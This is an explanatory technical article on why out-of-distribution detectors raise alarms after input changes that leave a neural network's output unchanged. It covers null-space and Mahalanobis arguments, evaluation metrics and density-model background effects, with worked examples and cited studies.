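# Over-sensitivity of out-of-distribution detectors to small input changes that do not affect a network's output

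## What an out-of-distribution detector measures and when its alarm is false

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs alongside a neural network and warns when an input looks unlike the network's training data. Engineers add one because an ordinary classifier assigns a label to every input. A network that sorts photographs of food will return the name of a dish even when a user uploads a selfie. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives that example and a more serious one, a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets a kind of scene absent from its training data. The term dates only from 2017, but by 2023 the benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, covered about forty methods.

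Detectors also raise alarms that seem unnecessary. When the light changes or a hospital buys a new scanner, the detector score can drop even though the network's predictions remain correct. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and three detectors ranked it as much less familiar, although the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. Over-sensitivity is a large change in detector score after an input change that leaves the network's output the same or nearly so. Whether the resulting alarm is a mistake depends on what the operator wants the detector for.

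### Score, threshold and alarm

A detector reduces each input to one number, the detector score, and compares it with a threshold. A score at or above the threshold passes the input as in-distribution, meaning drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. A score below it raises an alarm. (Some authors flip the sign, so that a high score marks an unfamiliar input. Here a low score is always the suspicious one.)

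*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to set the threshold. Engineers score in-distribution inputs that were not used in training and set the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it. The detector therefore has a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs, but that rate holds only while inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

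Detectors differ mainly in where the score comes from, and most belong to one of four families.

**Confidence-based detectors** use the logits, the network's raw class scores. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the highest class probability after softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The Energy score uses all the logits, and its basic form is log(exp ℓ₁ + … + exp ℓ_K) for a network with K classes and logits ℓ₁ to ℓ_K. It can clearly separate two images that have nearly the same MSP. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which an in-distribution image and an out-of-distribution image had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but Energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

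**Feature-based detectors** use the activations of a hidden layer, usually the last before the logits, to represent each input as a point z in feature space. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far z lies from the closest training points. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance from a class mean μ as √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)), where C is the covariance matrix of the training features. In effect, it divides the displacement along each direction by the spread of the training data in that direction. A displacement of 0.5 counts as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 1, and as 5 where it is 0.1.

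**Density-based detectors** use a separate generative model to estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. They raise the alarm when an input is improbable, and they need not use the classifier.

**Batch tests** compare a group of recent inputs with a reference group and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. They do not identify which inputs in the group are unusual.

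None of these scores directly measures what operators usually care about. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the first two families in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Low confidence means that no label the network was trained on scores clearly above the others, which also happens with a familiar but ambiguous picture. Distant features mean that the network's internal representation of the input is atypical. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate the two animals. Li and colleagues mostly discuss such missed detections, but the same mismatch between what the scores measure and what operators need can also cause needless alarms.

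### What has changed in the data

The literature classifies changes in the data by what happens to the labels. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones or cartoons replace photographs. The distribution of inputs P(x) changes, while the rule P(y|x) that links an input to its label does not. Semantic shift introduces kinds of object absent from training, like the airplane shown to the cat-and-dog network, for which no available answer is right.

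Whether an input counts as OOD depends on the task. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) explain in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a familiar object against a new background should not count as OOD for a network that classifies objects, but should for one that classifies scenes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky raise a harder case. If a network has learned to separate dogs from vehicles, a cat could be a new class or an unusual example of "animal", and the training labels don't determine which. Authors also disagree about whether inputs with covariate shift are OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) treats them as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them, whereas *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counts some as OOD because the network should not be expected to handle them.

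Shifts can also be classified by their consequences instead of their appearance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the network's risk, or average loss (for example, the share of wrong answers), above its level on the original data by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Any other shift is benign. The tolerance might be ten percentage points of accuracy in one application and one point in another. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, a study of networks for tabular data, set it at a drop in accuracy of about 4.8 points, which they derived from a bound on sampling error. One of their benign shifts, in census data on income, raised the network's accuracy by 9.4 points.

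Covariate shift can be benign or harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate a benign case with points spread evenly over a square and separated into two classes by a curve near one corner. In the new data, more of the points lie near that corner. The distribution of inputs has changed but the curve has not, so a network that learned the curve well keeps working. A test for any change in distribution would correctly report this change, but retraining the network because of it would bring very little benefit.

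### What an unchanged output can mean

The terms "benign" and "harmful" describe a body of data. For a single input, the corresponding question is whether the change affected the network's output, and studies define such an effect in at least three ways.

In the strictest sense, an input change does not affect the network's output if the logits stay identical. A confidence-based detector computes its score from the logits alone, so its score cannot change either. Only a detector that uses something else, such as hidden features or the raw input, can be over-sensitive in this sense.

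In a looser sense, a change does not affect the output if the predicted label stays the same. The logits can still change a lot. MSP may fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the label, and Energy can change even when the probabilities do not. For example, if a network with two classes outputs logits of 4 and 0, the leading class has a probability of 0.982 and the Energy score is 4.02. Adding 5 to both logits raises the Energy score to 9.02 but leaves the probability at 0.982, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. Subtracting 5 from both instead would lower the score to −0.98, which could set off an alarm even though the class probabilities are unchanged.

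The third meaning is that the answer is still correct. Checking this requires the true label, which the detector lacks and the operator may learn only later or never. The other two meanings can hold when this one does not. A network that calls a dog a cat both before and after a slight blur has kept its label but is wrong both times. If someone replaces the dog in a picture with a fox and the network returns exactly the same logits, its answer of "dog" goes from right to wrong.

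A count of false alarms means little unless its author states the standard for calling an alarm false. An alarm may be false because the input came from the in-distribution data source, because the network's output did not change, or because the network's answer was correct, so the same alarms can yield three different counts.

### Three jobs for one detector

The standards differ because people use detectors for different purposes. Some users want to find new classes so that they can collect examples and extend the network. Others want to catch the network's errors, whatever their cause. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call these new-class detection and failure detection, and note that in failure detection, inputs from new classes are errors by definition because no available label fits. A third group wants to be alerted to any unfamiliar input. The survey by Yang and colleagues puts factory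 inspection and forgery detection here, since inspectors are looking for surface differences on otherwise ordinary objects.

The table takes a network that sorts cats from dogs and judges an alarm on each of four inputs by these purposes.

| Input that raises the alarm | To find new classes | To find the network's errors | To find unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog, labelled "dog" | False | False | Right |
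| Blurred dog, labelled "cat" | False | Right | Right |
| Ordinary dog photograph, labelled "cat" | False | Right | False |
| Airplane, labelled "dog" | Right | Right | Right |

Most of the evidence on over-sensitivity concerns images like a blurred photo of a dog that the network still labels correctly. Whether an alarm on such an image is useful depends on what the engineer wants to detect, even when the detector and its score are the same. An engineer who wants to catch labeling errors will consider the alarm a nuisance, but one who wants to know when the camera has gone out of focus will find it useful, perhaps because the next picture will be blurrier.

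### How the usual metrics treat a harmless change

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but can't show how many alarms an operator should expect. It also depends on which inputs the researcher puts in each group. Reacting to blur raises a detector's AUROC if blurred images of dogs are in the OOD group and lowers it if they are in the in-distribution group.

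The other common figure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and its name misleads. Most papers treat in-distribution inputs as the "positive" group. A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector wrongly accepts, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution ones. That is a rate of missed detections. It does not measure alarms on harmlessly altered inputs, which as a rule appear in neither group. (Zhang and colleagues reverse the convention in OpenOOD v1.5 and count OOD inputs as positive, so that their FPR95 does measure alarms on in-distribution data. A reader who compares figures across papers has to check.)

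The fraction of inputs that a detector flags depends on their scores and the threshold, not on the network's accuracy, so a harmless change can cause many false alarms. Suppose that the scores of clean in-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the detector flags the 5% of them that fall below −1.645. Now suppose that a harmless change, such as dimmer lighting, lowers every score by one standard deviation without changing the network's answers. The threshold is then only 0.645 standard deviations below the new mean, and the detector flags about 26% of inputs, five times as many as before. A drop of half a standard deviation would give 13%, and a drop of two would give 64%.

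The dimmer lamp would not affect the published FPR95 on images of new objects, because neither those images nor the clean ones have changed. If a researcher labelled the dimmed images OOD, the detector would have an AUROC of 76% and an FPR95 of 74%. Those figures would suggest a weak detector that misses most of what it should catch, yet the operator would face a fivefold increase in alarms.

Batch tests magnify the effect, because averaging reduces the noise that hides a small shift. A change that lowers scores by 0.3 standard deviations raises the alarm rate for single inputs from 5% to only 9%. With the same 5% false-alarm rate on clean data, a test on the mean score of 128 inputs, the batch size Nguyen and colleagues used, would raise an alarm on about 96% of batches. The test correctly detects the shift, but the shift may not require any action.

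### What needless alarms cost

The direct harm from a false alarm is interruption. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention delays and a substantial rise in the cost of running a network. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that an alarm may even lead an operator to halt the system and retrain it.

Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore warnings or loosen the threshold until the warnings stop. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 100 new objects, and the detector catches 90 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other inputs, the operator sees 585 alarms, of which roughly one in six or seven is genuine. After the harmless change in the calculation above, and assuming the detector still catches the same 90 objects, there are about 2,660 alarms and one in thirty is genuine. Guarrera and colleagues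 also warn that an attacker could deliberately flood a detector with false alarms to make the system less sensitive to inputs that really are OOD.

Experiments by Guarrera and colleagues show that alarm rates can change even when no image has changed. They set a single threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate overall, judged by data source, and then counted alarms in each class. With a detector that uses the highest logit as its score, on ImageNet-1K (a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), the rate ranged from zero for some classes to 27% for the worst. With a nearest-neighbour detector on German traffic signs, one class of sign set off the alarm 67.5% of the time. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of classes. If classes with high false-alarm rates become more common, the overall rate rises, even though each image looks as it did in training and the network gives it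 the same answer.

Guarrera and colleagues give each predicted class its own threshold. This lowered the worst class's alarm rate to 10% on ImageNet-1K and 6.7% on the traffic signs, but the detectors also missed more OOD images. The average share missed rose from 57% to 65% on ImageNet-1K and from 49% to 61% on the traffic signs. They tested only changes in class proportions and left covariate shift to future work. There is little reason to expect that separate thresholds alone would prevent false alarms under covariate shift. If a dimmer lamp lowers the scores in every class by one standard deviation, a detector with a separate 5% threshold for each class will flag about 26% of the inputs in each.

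## Theory: distance in feature space and effect on the output

Over-sensitivity comes from the detector's score, so changing the threshold does not remove its cause. The detector and the network compute different functions of the same input, so an input change can affect the score a lot while barely changing the network's output. Basic calculus and linear algebra show when this happens.

### Two gradients that need not agree

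Let f(x) be the network's logits for an input x, let s(x) be the detector score, and let d be a small change to the input. To a first approximation,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d

s(x + d) ≈ s(x) + g · d

J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits, with one row for each logit and one column for each number in the input. The gradient g gives the rate at which the detector's score changes with each input number. For a small input change d, the logits stay fixed if J d = 0, and the score stays fixed if g · d = 0. A detector that ignores every small change with no effect on the logits must therefore have g · d = 0 whenever J d = 0. This happens only if g is a weighted sum of the rows of J.

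This condition is hard to meet. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With 1,000 logits, J has at most 1,000 independent rows, so the changes that leave every logit fixed fill a space of at least 149,528 dimensions, and g has to be perpendicular to all of it. Confidence-based detectors always meet the condition because their score is a function of the logits, so by the chain rule its gradient is a linear combination of the rows of J. A detector that measures distance between hidden features is not guaranteed to meet it, because training adjusts J until the network gets its labels right but does not adjust g to match.

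The mismatch remains even if the detector's assumptions hold perfectly. Suppose that the features z of each class follow a normal distribution with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix C that all classes share, as the Mahalanobis method assumes. Minus half the squared distance from z to class c is then

−½ zᵀC⁻¹z + μ_cᵀC⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c

The first term does not involve the class mean, so it is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write out the classifier that follows from these assumptions without this term, but the term remains in the distance. If there are more features than classes, some changes in z alter the squared distance to every class by the same amount and leave all the class probabilities unchanged.

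### An example with two features

Suppose a network has two features. It answers "positive" or "negative" according to the sign of feature 1, which has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. Feature 2 has a standard deviation of 0.1 and does not affect the answer. Both features have a mean of zero and are independent, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is a² + b²/0.01. If the features are normally distributed, the share of training points farther than r from the mean by this measure is exp(−r²/2). A detector that flags the farthest 5% therefore has a threshold of √(−2 ln 0.05), or about 2.45.

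An input at (1, 0) has a distance of 1. Moving it to (1, 0.5) leaves feature 1 unchanged, so the answer is still "positive", but the squared distance rises to 1 + 0.25/0.01 = 26 and the distance to about 5.1, more than twice the limit. A move of 0.23 would be enough to raise the alarm. A move from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) is four times as long as the move to (1, 0.5) and changes the answer to "negative", but the distance is 1 at both ends, so the detector raises no alarm.

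Dividing by the training spread causes the false alarm. Ordinary Euclidean distance would rise only from 1 to 1.12, below the 5% limit of about 2. A small spread means that feature 2 varied little in the training data, but the formula does not account for whether the feature affects the network's output.

The gradients alone do not fully capture this effect. At (1, 0), the slope of the distance along feature 2 is zero because the distance is at its minimum along that feature, so the rise to 5.1 comes entirely from curvature. At (1, 0.1), an ordinary training point, the slope is about 7.1 along feature 2 and 0.7 along feature 1.

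Most Mahalanobis detectors measure the distance to the nearest class mean instead of an overall mean, but they have the same asymmetry. With class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the harmless move raises the distance from 0 to 5 and the label flip leaves it at 0. The limit of 2.45 is less robust than this asymmetry because it assumes normally distributed features. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that the length of the feature vector varies so much in real networks that the features severely violate this assumption. Setting the threshold from held-out data will give a different limit, but a feature that rarely varies will still count for more than its effect on the output justifies.

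### What the last layer discards

In the last layer of a typical classifier the argument needs no approximation. That layer computes the logits as W z + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. If n is a vector with W n = 0, then

W(z + n) + b = W z + W n + b = W z + b

The null space of W, the final layer's weight matrix, is the set of vectors n for which Wn = 0. Adding any of these vectors to the features leaves every logit unchanged, however long the vector is. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add one more direction to the null space. Moving the features along it raises all the logits equally, which changes the Energy score but not the class probabilities.

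When a network has fewer features than classes, as vision transformers often do, W may have no null space. Feature space can still have directions along which a large move barely changes the logits.

In *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) demonstrated the effect by adding noise from a network's null space to an image. The network's output was the same for both images, although a person would have seen that the noisy one was corrupted. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which a change too small for a person to notice produces a large change in the output.

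Cook and colleagues extend the argument to every layer that has fewer outputs than inputs. Their proof for hidden layers is incomplete because it assumes that adding a vector to the input adds a corresponding vector to the hidden activations, which nonlinear layers do not guarantee. The result holds exactly when a vector from the null space of the first layer's weights is added to the input, or when one from the null space of the last layer's weights is added to the features.

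### Detectors that read the discarded part on purpose

The null-space analysis (NuSA) of Cook and colleagues detects out-of-distribution inputs using the part of the feature vector that a layer discards. Its score is the length of the part the layer uses divided by the length of the whole vector. If the used part has length 3 and the discarded part has length 4, the whole vector has length 5 and the score is 0.6. If the discarded part grows to 12, the score falls to 0.24, but the logits stay exactly the same. NuSA flags inputs with low scores, so it is over-sensitive by design, even when an unchanged output is defined strictly as identical logits.

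Cook and colleagues tested NuSA on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a small classifier on five of the classes and used the other five as unknown objects, repeating this for all 252 possible combinations. NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but did worse than three, including a nearest-neighbor method. The test somewhat overstates how well all the methods detect unknown objects, because the features came from a larger network that had already been trained on all ten classes.

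*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) finds the directions along which the training features vary most, which span the principal space. It then measures the length of the residual, the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside this space. ViM multiplies this length by a constant to put it on the same scale as the largest logit, and treats the product as the logit of an extra class meaning "none of the above". The detector outputs the softmax probability of that class, and a high value marks an unfamiliar input.

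The probability of "none of the above" can be very sensitive to the length of the residual. If an input's largest real logit and its extra logit are both 10, and its other logits are too small to matter, this probability is 0.50. If a change to the input then lengthens the residual by 30% without changing the real logits, the extra logit rises to 13 and the probability to 0.95.

Wang and colleagues had good reason to accept this sensitivity. On a network trained on ImageNet-1K, with photographs of textures as the OOD data, the residual alone reached an AUROC of 97.7% and NuSA reached 95.5%. MSP reached 79.8%, and the best method that used only logits or probabilities reached 86.9%. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, MSP did better than the residual, with 87.9% against 76.8%. The average residual was 4.65 on iNaturalist and 8.16 on textures, so the residual detector had a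 weaker signal on iNaturalist. ViM combines the residual with the logits and averaged 90.9% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.6% for the Mahalanobis distance.

To explain why features that the classifier does not use reveal new objects, Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls features toward the directions of the known classes and pulls the features of unfamiliar objects along with them. Training exerts no such pull in the null space, because changes to the features there do not affect the loss. The network behaves in those directions much like one with random weights, and its activations still reflect the contents of the image.

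Some new objects produce exactly the same logits as a familiar one, like the fox that replaces a dog in the earlier example. Any score computed from the logits is then the same for both animals. If their last-layer features differ, the difference is a null-space vector, so a detector that uses those features can detect the fox only by responding to movement in the null space. It will then also respond to a harmless change in the same direction.

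Several newer detectors remove a part of the feature vector that the classifier uses and look for more specific patterns in the remainder. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, remove only the component along the weights of the predicted class. They found that the remainder points in a characteristic direction for inputs that belong to each class and in other directions for OOD inputs. The remainder can still affect the other logits, so their description of it as what the classifier discards is not quite right. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8) for "cat". An input with features (1, 0) has logits of 1 and 0.6 and gets the label "dog". Adding (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the dog weights, changes the logits to 1 and 1.4 and the label to "cat". Some alarms from such a detector will therefore coincide with changes in the output.

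### Do the unimportant directions do the detecting?

Mahalanobis detectors do not single out the null space, so whether they rely on directions that matter little for classification is an empirical question. Kamoi and Kobayashi investigated this because the method worked well despite its implausible assumption of a shared covariance. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as OOD data. They then used principal component analysis to find 512 perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by the variance of the training data along each. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term per direction, y²/λ, where y is the displacement along that direction and λ is the training variance along it. They could therefore leave out terms and observe the effect.

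The nine highest-variance directions of the 512 in feature space accounted for about 70% of the variance, and nine directions are enough to separate ten class means. A simple classifier that used only these nine reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. With the other 503 it reached 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%. Detection, by contrast, worked better with the 503 low-variance directions (94.1% AUROC) than with the top nine (88.1%). Using all 512 gave 93.9%. Euclidean distance, which does not magnify low-variance directions, scored 89.3%.

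Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the nearest class mean from each feature vector before finding the directions for these detection figures, but not for the classification test, so the two sets of directions differ. They also ran the detector without class means, which makes the comparison fair. It scored 93.9% both with all the directions and with only the low-variance ones.

The result fits the two-feature example, but it is weaker evidence of over-sensitivity than it seems. The classification test shows that the 503 directions carry little information about the class, but not that moving the features along them leaves the network's own logits unchanged. The top nine directions also detect most of the house numbers by themselves. Finally, the experiment tests new objects rather than harmless changes to familiar ones.

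Later work shows that the pattern depends on the network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated this kind of test on large pretrained image networks, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. They rebuilt the Mahalanobis score from only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions and varied how many they kept. For one vision transformer, the score detected OOD images best when it relied mainly on low-variance directions. For some other networks, it needed only a few of the highest-variance directions, and for others it needed nearly all directions.

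The work of Zöngür and colleagues is closer to the question of over-sensitivity, because they sorted feature directions by their effect on the logits instead of by variance. They split the features of a ResNet-50 into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that has little or no effect, and scored each input by how closely the direction of its features matched that of similar training images. Near-OOD data contain new classes that resemble the training classes, and far-OOD data contain plainly different images such as textures.

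| Features that the detector uses | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Part with a large effect on the logits | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| All features | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Part with little or no effect | 67.5% | 92.7% |

The part of the feature space that the classifier hardly uses is the most helpful for spotting images very different from the training data (far-OOD) and the least helpful for spotting similar ones (near-OOD). In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) report a similar divide on a ResNet-50, where ViM beat MSP on far-OOD data by 92.6% to 85.2% but lost to it on near-OOD data by 72.0% to 76.0%. They raised ViM's near-OOD figure to 77.4% by adding a distance measured in 16 directions that are especially active for the predicted class. Ignoring the part that the classifier hardly uses would thus weaken a detector most on far-OOD data.

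The variance of the training data along a direction in feature space does not determine how much that direction affects the output. In the ResNet-50 that Zöngür and colleagues studied, the direction that raises all logits equally has no effect on the class probabilities, yet it aligns most closely with the direction of highest variance. When they defined the discarded part of the feature space by low variance alone, far-OOD AUROC was 71.6%. Moving this direction into the discarded part raised it to 90.6%. A Mahalanobis detector divides by the variance along each direction, so it reacts weakly to changes along high-variance directions like this one.

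Someone who does not know what new objects to expect cannot tell which feature directions are safe to drop. Li and colleagues kept only the directions that helped detection in four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to use the OOD images themselves to choose the directions, and the 32 directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist.

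### How often real changes take these directions

The derivations prove that some directions in feature space do not affect the output but have a large effect on the detector's score. They cannot show how often a new scanner, a dirty lens or a cloudy day moves the features along these directions. Blur and dim light move the features in particular directions, which depend on the image and on what the network learned. In a ResNet-50, the null space of the last layer has at least 1,048 of the 2,048 feature dimensions, so a random displacement would have, on average, at least 51% of its squared length in that space. This average need not hold for displacements caused by blur or dim light.

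The distance also depends on which training images the engineer uses to estimate the spread of each feature. Suppose that feature 2 in the earlier example responds to the tint a scanner gives its images, and that all the training images came from one scanner. If images from several scanners had raised the feature's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5, the point (1, 0.5) would have a distance of 1.4 instead of 5.1. The detector would then not flag it, even though the scanner, the network and the network's answer would be the same.

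The few available measurements give mixed results. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-100 photographs to imitate a failing sensor. They split the features into high-variance and low-variance parts, measured nearest-neighbor distance in each, and divided each distance by its own standard deviation on the training data. Detection of the noisy images rose from 79.7% to 94.9% AUROC, which suggests that noise clearly changes the low-variance part. Peng and colleagues count this as a success because they want to know when a sensor fails. However, the noisy photographs keep their correct labels, and the experiment treats all of them as inputs to detect, including any that the network still classified correctly.

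In their theoretical argument, training compresses the low-variance part, so the standard deviation σ of its distances shrinks. A new object that adds a fixed amount Δ to the distance then gets a score of at least Δ/σ. With Δ = 0.1, this minimum is 2 when σ is 0.05 and 10 when σ is 0.01. The algebra doesn't depend on what causes Δ, so the same minimums apply to a harmless change that adds 0.1 to the distance.

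*MaRS* (2026) reports a milder effect for a pair of pathology datasets. Relative to the spread of the in-distribution data, the OOD images deviated 1.64 times as much in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones. By contrast, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that in medical networks, changes in the color of an artifact such as ink tend to follow high-variance directions, to which the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) weights each shift by the network's gradient rather than by variance, so shifts perpendicular to the gradient have little effect on the score.

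## Density models and the weight of background pixels

A density-based detector scores an image x by its log-likelihood, log p(x), under a generative model trained on the training images without their labels. Feature-based detectors can overreact to changes that do not affect the classifier's output, but they use the classifier's own features, while a density-based detector does not. It would therefore flag the same inputs if the classifier were replaced with one that sorts the same images by some other property.

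### How the background outweighs the object

Some generative models go through an image one pixel at a time and predict each pixel from the ones before it. The log-likelihood is then a sum with one term per pixel:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

The sum gives no extra weight to the pixels that show the object. Suppose a picture of a dog has 1,000 pixels, and 900 of them show the wall behind the dog. If new wallpaper lowers the term for each background pixel by 0.05, the total falls by 45. If replacing the dog with a new kind of animal lowers the term for each of the 100 object pixels by 0.2, the total falls by only 20, even though each of those terms fell four times as much.

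Suppose also that the totals for ordinary images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, so that the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 25 below the average. For an image that starts at the average, the detector flags the wallpaper but not the new animal. The first result is a false alarm if the classifier still outputs "dog", and the second is a missed detection. A plainer wall can make the animal even harder to detect, because if it raises each background term by 0.05, the total ends up 25 above where it started.

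Background pixels can therefore cause both kinds of error, but the best-known experiments measured only missed detections.

### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10 photographs and computed the likelihood of house-number images from the SVHN dataset. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and SVHN images averaged 2.39. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of the house-number images was higher by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

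Glow gave the same reversed result when trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST (2.96 against 1.83). Two other kinds of generative model also ranked both pairs of datasets in the wrong order, and averaging five Glow models did not help.

Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have roughly the same mean but vary less. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reduce this to one dimension. If p is a normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then log p(x) is −0.92 − x²/2. Its average is −1.42 for data from p, but −0.92 for data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the second set looks more probable although it comes from another distribution. Over 3,072 independent values, this gap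 of about 0.5 per value adds up to roughly 1,500.

Harmless changes to an image can also shift its likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues pulled pixel values toward mid-gray, the likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and the house-number images. Their approximation for a simplified version of Glow also implies that higher contrast lowers the likelihood. Brighter, harsher light could therefore make a detector flag a familiar object. This is an inference from the formula, since Nalisnick and colleagues did not run the altered images through a classifier or count alarms.

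### Subtracting the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the wrong ranking to background pixels. They trained PixelCNN++, a model that predicts pixels one at a time, on Fashion-MNIST and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's log-likelihood and its proportion of empty background pixels.

Their correction needs a second model, q, with the same architecture. It learns from damaged copies of the training data, in which a random selection of pixels (10% to 20% in most of their experiments) have been swapped for other values. The damage breaks up the objects but leaves the general statistics of the background mostly intact. If the background B and the object O are independent, the difference between the two log-likelihoods splits into two parts:

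log p(x) − log q(x) = [log p(B) − log q(B)] + [log p(O) − log q(O)]

If both models capture the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero. In the wallpaper example, both log-likelihoods fall by 45, so their difference stays the same. The new animal might lower log p by 20 but log q by only 5, because q never learned the shapes of dogs, and the difference would then fall by 15. The background cancels less completely when the models match less closely. If log q fell by only 40 for the new wallpaper, the score would still drop by 5.

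Ren and colleagues tested the ratio on images and on fragments of bacterial DNA. For the DNA, they used an LSTM network to predict each letter from the earlier ones.

| Training data | OOD data | Model | AUROC, log-likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | PixelCNN++ | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| Bacteria discovered before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | LSTM | 62.6% | 75.5% |

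In DNA, GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, corresponds to the background of an image. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and strongly affected the log-likelihood, so a fragment from an unknown species could score higher than one from a known species because of its GC-content alone. The likelihood ratio was much less sensitive to GC-content.

All three comparisons involve new objects or new species, so they show that the ratio catches inputs that plain likelihood missed. They do not show that it prevents false alarms on familiar objects. For the CIFAR-10 test, Ren and colleagues even chose the second model's settings by how well the ratio detected grayscale copies of CIFAR-10 images. Removing color does not change an image's correct label, so this procedure favors settings that raise alarms on familiar objects.

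### The ratio depends on the alternative

Zhang and Wischik disagree that the likelihood ratio repairs a fault in density models. In their view, a low p(x) identifies outliers, and separating two distributions is a different task that p(x) shouldn't be expected to do. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test for that second task. If an input comes either from p_in or from a known alternative, p_out, then comparing p_in(x)/p_out(x) with a threshold misses the fewest inputs from p_out of any test with the same false-alarm rate.

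An operator rarely knows p_out, so every such detector uses a stand-in. Using likelihood alone amounts to a constant stand-in, which treats every possible image as equally probable. Ren and colleagues used damaged training data. Another method adds the image's compressed size in bits to its base-2 log-likelihood, which amounts to a stand-in that assigns higher probability to images that compress well.

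The choice can reverse the answer. Take p_in as the normal density with standard deviation 1 again, and compute log p_in(x) − log p_out(x), where a negative number points to the alternative:

| Assumed alternative | Score at x = 0.05 | Score at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | −2.2 | +443 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 10 | +2.3 | −2.2 |

Both rows use the same model of the training data, but the detector flags the input near zero in one row and the input at 3 in the other.

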